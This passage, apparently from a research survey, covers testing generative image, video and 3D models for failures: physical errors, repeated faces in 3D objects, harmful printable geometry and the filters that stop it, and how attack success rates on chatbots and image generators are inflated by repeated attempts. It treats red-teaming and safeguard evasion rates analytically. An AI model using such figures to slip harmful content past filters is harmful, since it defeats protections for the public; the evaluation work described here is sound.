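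In about 43% of all pairs, the judge detected no difference between the actions in the two videos. This figure covers both driving and robot scenes, and both good and weak generators. It is approximate because Cai and colleagues derived it by sorting the judge's written explanations into categories. On a sample of 421 cases, the judge agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%).

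The next table shows how often the three leading generators produced the right difference in outcome for robot arms.

| What differs between the two prompts | Pairs | Grok Imagine | Veo 3.1 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where the gripper releases the object | 20 | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| whether the object is rigid or soft | 15 | 53% | 60% | 27% |
| how hard the arm pushes or pulls | 20 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
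| where the gripper closes | 22 | 36% | 55% | 41% |
| how slippery the table is | 15 | 40% | 20% | 27% |
| how heavy the object is | 15 | 27% | 27% | 0% |
| whether the gripper closes too early | 22 | 18% | 23% | 36% |

The table shows that all three generators have trouble with weight and timing. In one timing example, the gripper should have closed in mid-air and missed a marker pen, but the pen ended up in its grip. A single pair changes the table's percentages by five to seven points, so they don't establish which generator is best at a given task.

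Cai and colleagues suggest that generators respond to what is visible and neglect hidden properties. This fits the results for weight, since a light and a heavy object can look identical. It doesn't explain the results for timing, because a gripper's closing is visible. A simpler possibility is that training videos contain many successful grasps and few failed ones, so a gripper near an object usually leads to a grasp.

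Driving results were just as uneven. Grok Imagine showed the right difference in every pair comparing gentle with hard acceleration. It also got the outcome right in 83% of pairs that tested whether accelerating changed the distance to another vehicle, but in none of the corresponding pairs about braking. In another example, a generator drew a convincing snowy road, but the car stopped in the same distance as on a dry one.

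The paper stresses failures that nobody could detect by watching one video at a time, but these are fairly rare. Of the 314 pairs in which both videos passed every individual check, only 26 (8.3%) failed on the outcome. Most of the other failing pairs must therefore contain at least one video that fails a check on its own, often because the generator ignored the instruction.

When Cai and colleagues added the expected outcome to the prompts for Grok Imagine, its outcome score rose by only about 7 percentage points. The model's main difficulty therefore seems to be carrying out the instruction rather than predicting the result.

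TrafficImag includes a similar paired test with much better results. Li and colleagues compared 45 pairs of videos, each with one video that included a change to the traffic and one that didn't. Both videos met all four conditions in 36 pairs, and in 30 of those pairs the affected vehicle changed its timing or its place in the order as expected. The generators received detailed instructions about routes, order and timing, which could explain much of the difference. The scenarios may also have been easier, since 80% of these pairs passed, compared with 55% of single videos in the main test.

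### Does the output look right and still break a rule of the field?

Many of these examples seem to fail in the same way: the output looks convincing but breaks a rule specific to the field. Surgery provides the strongest evidence because the same surgeons scored the videos for both appearance and surgical content. After eight seconds, the appearance score was still above 3 for both kinds of operation, while all other scores had fallen below 2. Most viewers without surgical training could not have spotted an unsuitable next step.

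The pattern holds less strictly for driving, because anyone can recognise some of TrafficImag's failures, such as cars that appear from nowhere or drive through one another. Other evidence fits the pattern better. DrivingGen finds that good visual quality and realistic motion often don't occur together, and a viewer has to know the junction to recognise an illegal exit.

In medical images, the gap between realism and accuracy depends on the body part. Gemini 2.0 Flash's edited spines were clearly more realistic than accurate, but its edits to skin and noses were about as accurate as they were realistic. Across all body parts, its visual quality of 0.72 was only slightly higher than its accuracy of 0.68. The impossible scans break rules of anatomy, but many of those rules are common knowledge, such as where the toes are.

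The robot videos fit worst. No one needs training in robotics to know that a gripper can't pick up a pen if it closes too early, and many of the videos also look wrong. Seedance 2.0 did best on the physics check for single videos, but it passed only 74.0% of the time. Common faults included objects that changed shape or jumped from place to place.

The pattern therefore fits surgery and some failures in driving and medical images well, but not robot arms. This affects which judges a tester can use. An ordinary vision-language model might detect a floating pen if asked the right question, but to detect an illegal turn it also needs the rules of the junction.

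### Using expert tests to guide a search

TrafficImag checks each scenario against a map of legal routes. In an automated search, this check would also prevent testers from recording a generator failure when the generator was only following an instruction to take an illegal route. After generation, a judge could compare the vehicle's path with the same map. A tester could reuse each junction's map for as many scenarios as the budget allows.

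A language model can write new pairs from the six physical variables in *What-If World*: friction, material, obstacles, position, force and timing. If timing is a weak point, the search can add more pairs about timing, which a fixed test can't do. The new pairs need careful checks, because a bad pair could be mistaken for a failure of the generator. Cai and colleagues rejected about 37% of the pairs their human writers drafted, mainly because the action didn't fit the picture or the wording was too vague, and a language model would probably make similar mistakes.

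Written criteria can also make an automatic judge more reliable. In MedEBench, GPT-4o's rankings of editing accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with human rankings when it was given only the editing instruction, and 0.79 when it was also given a description of the expected change. CLIP similarity between the edited picture and the real result had a correlation of only 0.35 with human rankings. A search for medical errors should therefore produce a description of the correct result with every prompt.

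Slow video generation limits how many pairs such a search can test. The open generators in *What-If World* took 20 to 40 minutes per video on one graphics processor, which allows only 18 to 36 pairs a day.

Red-teaming is hardest to automate in surgery. A vision-language model can probably answer some questions based on SurgVeo's error categories, such as whether an instrument appears that was not in the opening frame. Judging whether the next step suits the operation is harder, and none of these studies shows that an automatic judge can do it. A search could use the simpler questions to discard obvious failures and leave the remaining videos for surgeons to assess.

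## What fails in generated 3D objects?

A generated 3D object has to look right from every side, and its shape has to match its surface. Suppose a developer generates a stop sign for a driving simulator and the red face also appears on the back. The sign will then seem to apply to traffic coming the other way, even though it looks correct from the front. The errors in MultiMon's 3D examples, such as a dining table with too many chairs, are visible in a single picture, but many other 3D errors are not.

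### How text becomes a 3D object

One common method, *score distillation*, uses an ordinary image generator to guide the construction of the object. As Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, explain, the method became popular with a system called DreamFusion. The program starts with a rough shape and repeats four steps:

1. It renders a picture of the shape from a random camera position.
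2. It adds random noise to the picture.
3. The image generator receives the noisy picture and the prompt, and predicts the noise.
4. The program compares this prediction with the noise it added, then adjusts the shape so that its picture fits the prompt better.

The adjustment follows the gradient

gradient = average of [w × (predicted noise − added noise) × (change in picture / change in object)]

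Here w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise, and the average is over many camera positions and noise samples. The method needs no 3D training data, which is scarce. But the image generator receives only one picture at a time, so nothing checks that the front and back belong to the same object.

*Direct generation* avoids this by training a model on 3D objects. Shap-E, which was tested with MultiMon, works this way. It is fast, but the shortage of 3D data limits the detail and range of its objects. Unusual combinations are a particular risk. *Generative AI-based Prompt Evolution Engineering Design Optimization With Vision-Language Model* (Wong, Rios and colleagues, 2024) shows that Shap-E sometimes generated a misshapen car in disconnected pieces from the prompt "a fast car in the shape of a wing".

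Other systems generate one or more pictures and reconstruct an object from them. The image generator's mistakes carry over, so if a picture wrongly shows eight chairs, the object will probably have eight chairs too. A developer can test the image stage with the methods for image generators and test the reconstruction separately.

### Repeated faces

The best-known 3D failure is the *Janus problem*, named after the Roman god with two faces. A generated dog may have a normal face at the front and a second one on the back of its head, even though each view of it could pass as a photograph of a dog.

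Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the image generator's training data. They sampled 10,000 pictures from LAION-2B, a large web collection, sorted them into front, side and back views with a CLIP-based classifier, and found that front views dominated. Even when the camera is behind the dog during score distillation, the image generator tends to steer the picture towards a face, so choosing camera positions more evenly doesn't solve the problem. The researchers call the survey preliminary, and CLIP may be biased towards front views, but the explanation fits the errors well.

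Zhang and colleagues measured the problem with 124 prompts, rendering each object from four sides. They inspected the pictures by hand and counted an object as a failure if a face or part of one appeared where it shouldn't. They also tested a correction that needs no retraining. It generates 20 pictures of the object from behind, selects the best three, and steers the image generator's internal features towards those of the selected pictures. The view score in the table is computed automatically, and higher is better.

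| Method | Repeated faces | With correction | View score | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidDreamer | 58.1% | 48.4% | 30.16 | 30.95 |
| Magic3D | 68.2% | 56.4% | 32.17 | 32.85 |
| DreamFusion | 72.7% | 63.6% | 32.85 | 33.29 |

Chance could explain any one of the three improvements, but all three go in the same direction. About half or more of the objects still failed after the correction. The percentages for Magic3D and DreamFusion fit 110 objects, not 124, so some prompts were probably left out.

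The view score uses CLIP to compare the four pictures with the phrases "front view", "side view" and "back view", then averages the similarities. The correction raised the score for every method, as it should. But the score ranked the three methods in the wrong order. DreamFusion had the most repeated faces and the highest score, while LucidDreamer had the fewest and the lowest. The score may help a developer compare two versions of one method, but it is a poor guide for choosing between methods.

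These rates depend on the prompts, since objects without faces, such as vases, can't have repeated faces. They also come from older methods that all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they don't show how often current direct generators have the problem.

### Checking shape against appearance

A texture can hide errors in the shape underneath. *Eval3D* (Duggal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a plate of fried chicken and waffles where the waffles' grid is only painted on. As the plate turns, the syrup changes into a jar and the chicken merges with the waffles. Errors like these matter if someone puts the object in a simulator, because its shape determines how other things collide with it.

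Eval3D tests objects made from 160 prompts, half of them describing a single object and half describing several. It renders each object from 120 positions in a circle. Besides a rating of visual appeal, it has four measures:

- *Geometric consistency* compares the direction each part of the surface really faces with the direction it seems to face in the picture.
- *Semantic consistency* follows points on the surface from view to view and checks that an image encoder represents each point similarly.
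- *Structural consistency* gives one view to a model that predicts the other sides, then compares its predictions with the actual views.
- *Text-3D alignment* turns the prompt into questions, which a vision-language model answers from 12 of the views.

For geometric consistency, the program represents each direction as an arrow of length 1 and calculates

score = share of pixels where arccos(actual direction · apparent direction) < 23°

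Suppose the picture of a waffle suggests that the surface at one pixel slopes, with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), but the real surface there is flat, with direction (0, 0, 1). The dot product of the two directions is 0.8, an angle of about 37°, so the pixel fails. The apparent direction comes from a model that estimates depth from pictures, so that model's errors also lower the score.

The table shows the scores of six text-to-3D methods. The last row shows how often each measure agreed with people when comparing two objects.

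| Method | Geometric | Semantic | Structural | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextMesh | 83.1 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| DreamFusion | 88.3 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 50.8 |
| Magic3D | 94.1 | 61.5 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| ProlificDreamer | 77.1 | 59.5 | 75.1 | 76.9 |
| Gaussian Splatting | 67.9 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| MVDream | 85.8 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 67.7 |
| Agreement with people | 83.0% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 88.7% |

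No single measure is enough to judge these methods. ProlificDreamer followed the prompts best but had the lowest semantic consistency. The Gaussian Splatting method, which builds objects from many small blobs, kept content stable from view to view but produced noisy surfaces, the opposite of Magic3D's problem. Duggal and colleagues suggest that DreamFusion and Magic3D score well on geometry partly because they make simple, rounded shapes, which leave less room for inconsistency.

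The scores are also not success rates. Magic3D and DreamFusion scored 79.3 and 77.6 on structural consistency, yet Zhang and colleagues, using different prompts, found repeated faces in most of the objects these methods made. Text alignment can also miss repeated faces. It accepts an answer if one view and its neighbours support it, so a dog with two faces can still pass a check for whether it has a face.

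GPT-4V, an older general vision-language model, agreed with people only 46.9% of the time on whether texture and geometry matched, about as good as guessing. On structural consistency it agreed with them 68.9% of the time, practically the same as Eval3D. Eval3D's clear advantage is therefore in detecting mismatches between texture and geometry, which it can also locate on the object.

### Floating parts and trained judges

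*Gen3DEval* (Maiti, Agapito and Kokkinos, 2025) trained a vision-language model to choose the better of two 3D objects. It first collected more than 5,000 human comparisons of objects from 13 methods. Common defects included floating parts, disconnected components, repeated faces, uneven transparency, visible texture seams, and surfaces that were too smooth or irregular. *Gen3DEval* then added many of these defects to artist-made objects to create training pairs with a known answer.

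Gen3DEval evaluates each object from four pictures. On methods and prompts absent from its training data, its judgements agreed with people's 89% of the time about appearance and 86% about how well the object matched the text. Its accuracy on surface quality was 99% for artificial defects but only 67% for objects from unfamiliar methods, so artificial defects are evidently easier to recognise than the ones generators produce.

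Maiti and colleagues also admit that its assessments of objects with repeated faces can be "slightly erratic". This is a serious weakness for a search that would reward prompts based on those assessments. Floating parts are easier to detect because a program can count the separate pieces of a shape without using images. The expected number still depends on what the object is, since a table with four chairs should have several pieces.

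A judge can also examine the shape itself. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *DreamCS* that ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences between pictures, gave high scores to objects with flawed geometry. They trained their own judge on more than 30,000 3D shapes. A language model scored the shapes first, but it tended to overestimate their quality, so people checked and corrected the scores. Several text-to-3D methods produced better geometry when guided by this judge.

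### Harmful shapes

A 3D file can be unsafe in a way a picture can't, because someone may be able to print it. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied three categories: objects that can injure people directly, components or templates for restricted items, and realistic replicas of weapons. The inputs were pictures, so the results don't show how the same services respond to written requests.

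The researchers expanded 114 pictures into 1,057 test inputs and gave them to four open models and two commercial services. The inputs included toy and science-fiction guns for comparison. The commercial services produced geometry for 99.72% of requests and flagged three. These figures don't measure how often the results were dangerous. For the original pictures, the six models averaged between 2.9 and 3.4 on a 1-to-5 scale for preserving harmful features. A score of 3 means that the overall shape and proportions are right but fine details are not.

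The team searched three public libraries of 3D files for 83 seed objects to see whether such models add to what is already available. They found something broadly similar for 85.5% of the objects but an exact match for only 42.2%. A generator that works from a picture could therefore supply shapes that the libraries lack.

Liu and colleagues tested safeguards at three stages. Existing image filters caught at most 27.3% of the harmful inputs, because most were built for other kinds of content, such as nudity. A filter trained for this task caught 87.0% and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless look-alikes. They also retrained some generators to return a plain cube for harmful requests, and trained classifiers to check the finished shapes.

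The safeguards worked best together. On a harder test set that included disguised inputs, the trained filter let through about 30% of harmful cases. Adding the retrained generator reduced this to below 5%, and also checking the output reduced it to below 1%. The full system blocked about 11% of harmless requests. If 10 in every 1,000 requests were harmful, it would block about 109 harmless requests to stop those 10. Retraining failed on one family of generators, where it either had no effect or broke harmless objects into fragments. Without retraining, about 6% of harmful cases got through.

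### Unsafe edits that persist across views

Text prompts can also introduce unsafe content into an existing 3D scene. EditSplat, an editing system, renders the scene from several positions, has an image model edit each picture according to the prompt, and then adjusts the scene to match. *3DEditSafe* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that this last step can spread gore from a few edited pictures across the whole object, making it visible from many sides.

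The test used 20 openly unsafe prompts on six scenes and counted a result as unsafe if any view exceeded a threshold for CLIP similarity to an unsafe concept. The percentages are averages over the six scenes, and the counts are calculated from the paper's results for each scene.

| System | Results with an unsafe view | Implied count | Unsafe views |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditSplat | 72.2% | 13 of 20 | 34.7% |
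| Safety guidance for the image model only | 75.6% | 14 of 20 | 35.3% |
| 3DEditSafe | 38.9% | 7 of 20 | 19.0% |

Guidance for the image model alone made no clear difference. 3DEditSafe also checks the scene while the program is adjusting it, and adds the penalty

penalty = max(0, highest CLIP similarity to an unsafe concept − 0.16)

The penalty pushes the scene away from unsafe content in every view the program renders. It can also leave visible artifacts or weaken the edit.

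The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because 3DEditSafe is designed to lower CLIP similarity to unsafe concepts and the test measures success by the same kind of similarity. The test also misses some harm. Meng and colleagues show a bloodied face as an unsafe EditSplat result, yet their measure found no unsafe views for EditSplat in the face scene. Human ratings would be a stronger test.

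### Has anyone automated the search?

Very little published work since 2023 searches automatically for prompts that make text-to-3D generators fail. MultiMon's prompts were tried on Shap-E, but the search didn't use the resulting objects to choose new prompts. Liu and colleagues know of only one earlier safety study of text-to-3D models, which adapted harmful prompts from research on image generators.

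The closest work looks for good designs instead of failures. Wong and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find prompts that led Shap-E to generate cars with low air resistance. Each generation had ten prompts like "A fast car in the shape of wing", with "fast" and "wing" varied. The program simulated the airflow around the resulting cars and used the best three prompts to produce the next ten, for up to 100 generations. *LLM2TEA* (2024) also uses evolutionary methods with generators to discover new designs.

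An earlier version of the car search had an instructive problem. Some impractical cars, such as flat ones with no room for passengers, had very low air resistance, so the search kept them and produced more. Wong and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model estimate how likely it was that a picture showed a car, and added a penalty to the score, which the search tries to minimise:

penalty = −log(estimated probability)

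With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The change made practical designs over 20% more likely. A tester could reverse the penalty to reward prompts that produce malformed cars. But the model's input shows only one side of each car, so this search would miss a second windscreen at the back.

One obstacle is the time and computation needed to generate objects. Score distillation has to optimise each object separately, and Maiti and colleagues limited their benchmark to 80 prompts because of these demands. This matters less for fast direct generators. Wong and colleagues' search allowed up to 1,000 designs, the same as the number of rounds FLIRT ran on an image generator.

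Judging the results is probably the greater difficulty. Every object needs several views, and each view is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of views and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a faultless object at least once in 12 views is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A search for failures would collect many of these false alarms. Requiring two neighbouring views to show the same fault would lower the rate to about 3% under the same assumption. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because neighbouring pictures look alike and the judge may make the same mistake on both. The rule would also discard real faults visible from only one position, so people would need to check some of the objects that passed as well as those that failed.

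## Why are domain failures hard to find without targeting?

Tong and colleagues write that their driving examples, such as the car that ignores a red light, "would have been challenging to uncover without explicitly steering" MultiMon, but they did not test this. The claim is easy to defend for a domain that makes up a tiny share of ordinary prompts, especially if every test requires a new video. It is weaker for driving, because MultiMon produced some pairs about traffic without steering.

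### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a tester picks prompts at random from everything people ask a generator for. Let d be the share of prompts that belong to the domain, and p the share of those domain prompts on which the generator fails. Each prompt then has a chance of d × p of exposing a domain failure, and the chance of finding none in n prompts is

(1 − d × p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small, gives

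n ≈ −ln(0.05) / (d × p) ≈ 3 / (d × p)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 0.5% of general prompts are about driving and the generator fails on 5% of those driving prompts. The tester then needs about 3 / (0.005 × 0.05) = 12,000 general prompts. If every prompt is about driving, 3 / 0.05 = 60 prompts are enough. At one minute per video, the test takes 200 hours with general prompts and one hour with driving prompts.

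The 200-fold advantage is 1/d, so it depends only on how rare the domain is. If some steered prompts are off-topic, the advantage falls to r/d, where r is the relevance rate. The calculation also assumes that steered prompts fail as often as ordinary prompts about driving. They could fail less often if the language model writes mostly simple, familiar scenes.

Many real subjects appear in fewer than 0.5% of prompts. *VideoUFO* (Wang and Yang, 2025) sorted 1.67 million prompts that people had written for video generators into 1,291 topics. If all topics were equally common, each would make up about 0.08% of prompts. With the same 5% failure rate, a tester would need about 77,000 general prompts, or 54 days of video generation. This estimate is rough because topics differ in size and a domain like driving covers several.

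Models may also fail more often on some rare subjects. FailureAtlas, the search through a tree of concepts, found that the things and attributes Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly tended to be scarce in its training data. Chen and colleagues also found exceptions, such as badminton, which was fairly common in the data but still came out distorted.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a similar problem for language models, where a test of a few thousand queries can miss failures that appear among billions.

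However, the test takes 200 hours only if the tester makes a video for every general prompt. A language model could instead read the 12,000 prompts, keep the 60 or so about driving, and send only those to the generator. This is also a form of steering, but nobody has to write prompts for the domain. The calculation is a good argument against generating untargeted videos, but it doesn't show that a general collection of prompts is useless.

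### Losing a domain among 150 pairs

MultiMon's own search can miss a domain because other subjects can crowd it out of the 150 pairs that reach the categoriser. Generation time isn't the cause, since the search generates no images.

Suppose that 0.5% of the 2,131,440 colliding pairs from MS-COCO were about a particular domain. The scrape would then contain about 10,700 of them, plenty for finding patterns. But if the 150 pairs were a random sample, the categoriser would receive 0.75 domain pairs on average. The chance that it received none would be

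(1 − 0.005)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 47%

and the chance that it received at least three would be only about 4%. A language model can hardly identify a pattern from one or two examples. With steered scraping, all 150 pairs are about the domain.

In practice, the 150 pairs are those with the highest CLIP similarity, so a domain may be over- or underrepresented. For instance, many of them could be captions that reuse stock phrases. If a current language model read 10,000 pairs instead, about 50 would concern the domain, but the model might still group them under a general heading such as "spatial relations".

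### A small domain barely changes the average

An overall score is a weighted average. If a generator is right a share a of the time outside the domain and b within it, then

overall score = (1 − d) × a + d × b

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time in general but only 20% of the time in a domain that makes up 0.5% of the test. Its overall score is 79.7%, barely below the 80% it would get without that weakness. Standard tests may also leave the domain out. Wang and Yang point out that VBench's prompts cover only 79 objects, mostly common ones such as bicycles and cars.

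Failure rates can differ even between two large groups of prompts. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave five video generators the first frame and a caption of real clips that showed a clear physical process. The third-person clips covered movement, heat and light, while the first-person clips showed people working in kitchens. Two annotators with science or engineering degrees independently checked each generated video for violations of physics, such as an object that vanishes, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. At least one violation appeared in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person videos.

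The table shows the share of faulty videos for each generator. The last column pools the two groups, and about 78% of the pooled videos are third-person.

| Generator | Third-person | First-person | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% | 78% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% | 83% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% | 85% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% | 89% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% | 93% |

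A developer who needs first-person video, perhaps to train a household robot, would choose Kling based on the pooled figures, but Kling's first-person videos were faulty 96.4% of the time, compared with 83.5% for Wan, which ranks fourth overall. Wan isn't clearly better, though, because annotators rated the faults in its first-person videos as more severe than Kling's (3.49 against 3.05 on a five-point scale).

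These figures don't show that camera position causes the difference, because the two groups come from different collections and show different activities. Kitchen work may be harder to generate than a melting ice cube. The rates are also much higher than for ordinary prompts, since the researchers chose clips in which physics matters. But the change in ranking is a problem for anyone who relies on a pooled score, whatever its cause.

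Averages can also hide unusual cases within a familiar activity. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 80 everyday tasks with five tools: the regular tool, two unconventional but workable ones, such as a heavy book for cracking a walnut, and two impossible ones, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot. For an impossible tool, the correct output shows the attempt failing.

People then answered a checklist about each output, including whether the object ended up in the right state. The table shows, for two image and four video generators, the share of checklist items about the interaction that were correct when the prompt did not mention the outcome.

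| Generator | Regular tool | Unconventional tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (images) | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-Image-1 (images) | 75% | 52% | 48% |
| Veo 3.1 (video) | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Sora 2 (video) | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Wan 2.2 (video) | 51% | 28% | 30% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (video) | 47% | 34% | 20% |

Sora 2 scored 23 points lower with unconventional tools than with regular ones. In a general test where 5% of the tools were unconventional, this gap would lower its average by only about 1.2 points (0.05 × 23).

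Describing the correct result in the prompt barely helped. Sora 2 scored 70%, 46% and 47% with these prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that the generators reproduce familiar combinations of tools and tasks instead of reasoning about physical properties. That is plausible, but some of the errors are simpler failures to draw what the prompt requested. Across all eight generators tested, the average score for drawing the requested objects and setting fell by about 30 points from regular to impossible tools, slightly more than the 27-point fall for the interaction. If the sponge is missing or looks like a knife, the output reveals little about how well the generator models cutting.

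Other tests give some support to the same point. *WorldJen* (2026) reports that six video models scored within 3 points of each other on most VBench dimensions, with scores close to the maximum. In *Ego2Act* (2026), a test of first-person videos of everyday tasks, the generator Grok-1.5 scored 63.5 on household tasks and 82.4 on personal care, while Wan-2.7 scored 60.1 on personal care. Each area had only five cases, so different cases could change the scores a lot.

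In a broader comparison, Wang and Yang tested 16 video models on 791 topics, with ten user prompts per topic. A vision-language model described each video, and the video's score was the similarity between the embeddings of the description and the prompt. Each model's ten best topics scored 0.23 to 0.31 higher than its ten worst, which included "giant squid" and "animal cell".

Some of this gap is an artefact, since picking the extremes from 791 noisy averages always produces a gap. Some prompts are also harder to match with a description. But training data clearly matters. When the researchers trained one video model on clips they had collected for the users' topics, its ten worst topics averaged 0.442, compared with 0.401 after training on another collection of similar size. The ten best hardly changed (0.651 against 0.645), so someone who looked only at the strong topics would have missed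 the improvement.

### Failures that the judge doesn't recognise

A search can generate a domain failure and still record it as a correct output. A judge without surgical knowledge would probably have passed many of Veo 3's surgical videos, and one without a map of the junction could miss an illegal exit.

General vision-language models also miss faults that require no expertise. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed real videos with generated ones that all contained a clear physical fault. Sixteen untrained viewers and ten vision-language models decided whether each clip looked physically realistic. The measure was

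J = share of real clips judged realistic − share of generated clips judged realistic

A perfect judge would score 100%, and one that couldn't distinguish the two groups would score 0%. People scored 25% to 37% on third-person clips and 48% to 62% on first-person clips, depending on the generator. No vision-language model scored above 19% on third-person clips or 10% on first-person clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed over 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person ones.

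Missed failures make a search longer. If the judge recognises a share q of them, the number of prompts becomes

n ≈ 3 / (d × p × q)

With q at 10%, about Gemini's rate for first-person faults, the driving example would need 600 targeted videos or 120,000 general ones. Both numbers grow tenfold, so a poor judge isn't in itself a reason to target. Targeting helps because the tester knows the domain in advance and can hire surgeons or give the judge a map of the junction. In a general search, the tester would need experts and rules for every subject that might come up.

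### What MultiMon found without steering

The evidence that steering was necessary to find driving failures is weak. In their image study, Tong and colleagues compared MultiMon with a baseline that left out the search for colliding sentences, not the steering. They did not measure how many driving failures MultiMon finds with and without steering for the same amount of work.

Their examples suggest that the unsteered version would have found some. The paper's appendix lists 45 pairs that GPT-4 wrote from the general descriptions, and four of them are about traffic:

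- a street with "numerous cars" or "a handful of cars"
- a street with one traffic light or three
- a car driving down the road or parked beside it
- a car driving "at a leisurely pace" or "speeding"

If these 45 pairs were typical, about 9% of unsteered pairs would be about traffic. With steering, 95.0% of pairs were relevant, so it would produce about 11 times as many driving pairs from the same total. This gain is useful, but a tester could write 11 times as many unsteered pairs without difficulty, and MultiMon can check each pair with two embeddings. Steering would matter more once the tester started generating videos from the pairs.

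Most of the driving patterns were also on the general list, so a tester with only that list could have guessed that "the car is not stopping" would cause trouble.

However, none of the 45 pairs involves a road sign, the distance to the vehicle ahead, or a cyclist who could be mistaken for a pedestrian. Tong and colleagues may therefore be right about their 3D scene with the wrong sign, even if a general search could easily have found a car wrongly shown as moving or stationary. The 45 pairs are only a selection, so the 9% is a rough estimate.

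### What a targeted search leaves out

A targeted search finds failures only in areas someone has named. Some of the failures Chen and colleagues found with FailureAtlas are hard to imagine in advance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when the prompt specified a pink one, although it could draw a purple one. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane instead of a paper helicopter, and often failed to produce a recognisable screwdriver. FLUX.1-dev had trouble with a grey camera but not with cameras in other colours.

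Similar gaps could exist within a domain. A generator might draw ambulances correctly in every colour except the one a particular country uses, and a tester who asked only for lanes, signals and signs would miss the error.

A broad search can still miss domain failures because it covers each field thinly. Medical and health equipment accounts for about 26 of the 758 things in FailureAtlas's vocabulary, and Chen and colleagues deliberately left out most specialised terms. They also tested one thing at a time, so the search could not reveal a mistake in how two vehicles interact. A sensible tester would therefore devote most of the testing budget to the domain and keep some for prompts written without the domain in mind, such as those in user logs.

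### An experiment that would settle it

The closest existing comparison concerns the order of a search instead of its subject. When FailureAtlas tested the most suspicious combinations first, it needed about 12,500 tests to find 10,000 failures among things with two attributes. At the average failure rate for that group, 44%, the same number of tests would have found about 5,500. A similar comparison for driving could work as follows:

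1. Driving engineers decide in advance which prompts count as driving and what counts as a failure.
2. One language model writes prompts for one video generator under three conditions. In the *general* condition, its instructions don't mention driving. In the *filtered* condition, the instructions are the same, but a classifier keeps only the prompts about driving. In the *steered* condition, the instructions ask for driving scenes.
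3. The generator makes 2,000 videos for each condition. The researchers also record the cost of writing and filtering the prompts.
4. Engineers who don't know which condition a video came from look for driving failures. The researchers generate each failing prompt again with fresh random noise, to exclude one-off errors.
5. The engineers group the remaining failures into patterns and count how many each condition found, and how many it alone found.

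At one minute per video, the three conditions would take 100 hours on a single machine. If 9% of general prompts were about traffic and the generator failed on 5% of them, the general condition would produce about 9 driving failures and the other two about 100 each. If only 0.5% of general prompts were about the domain, the general condition would most likely produce none.

Comparing filtered with steered prompts would be the most informative, since both conditions spend nearly all their videos on driving. If both found the same patterns, the benefit of steering would be saving money on writing prompts. If 9% of general prompts were about driving, the language model would have to write about 22,000 to leave 2,000 after filtering, which is affordable, but at 0.5% it would have to write 400,000. If only the steered condition found failures such as the wrong following distance, Tong and colleagues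 would be right in a stronger sense, because no amount of filtering would have supplied the missing prompts. Any patterns found only with the filtered prompts would show what the steered language model had overlooked.

The researchers should repeat the experiment in a field such as surgery. Streets and cars are common in ordinary prompts, so a general search is much more likely to find failures in driving than in pituitary surgery.

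## How far can automatic judges and reported success rates be trusted?

Automatic judges are good enough to sort through thousands of outputs, but their verdicts alone are a poor measure of how often a generator fails. For the same method and generator, one judge can give a success rate of 50% and another 1%. The rate also depends on the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the definition of a failure.

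### Prompts, attempts and definitions

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of attacks on chatbots. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A helpful answer would be unlikely to break any provider's policy, but it would count as a successful attack. They found that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activity.

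Tests of image generators can have the same problem. Ma and colleagues tested their system, ADVPIE, on categories that include spam, public health and politics as well as violence and nudity. One political starting prompt describes citizens lining up to vote at a small-town polling station. The paper defines political content as anything that may influence political processes, so a judge could flag a faithful picture of that queue. On the commercial Stable Diffusion service, Gemma 3 counted 47.5% of ADVPIE's political attempts and 58.2% of its spam attempts as successes, compared with 15.5% of its sexual ones. Leaving out spam, public health and politics would barely change the overall rate (52.3% instead of 50.5%), but the figures for politics and spam are hard to interpret as rates of harm.

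More attempts also raise the rate. If each image has a chance p of being unsafe and the images are independent, the chance that at least one of k images is unsafe is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each image has a 10% chance of success, the reported rate is 10% with one image per prompt, 27% with three, as in ADVPIE's tests, and 41% with five, as in ART's. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a chatbot study that reported 89% for its own method, which had 392 attempts at each prompt, and 31% for a rival, which had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the 160 plain prompts 50 times each on Llama 2, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge.

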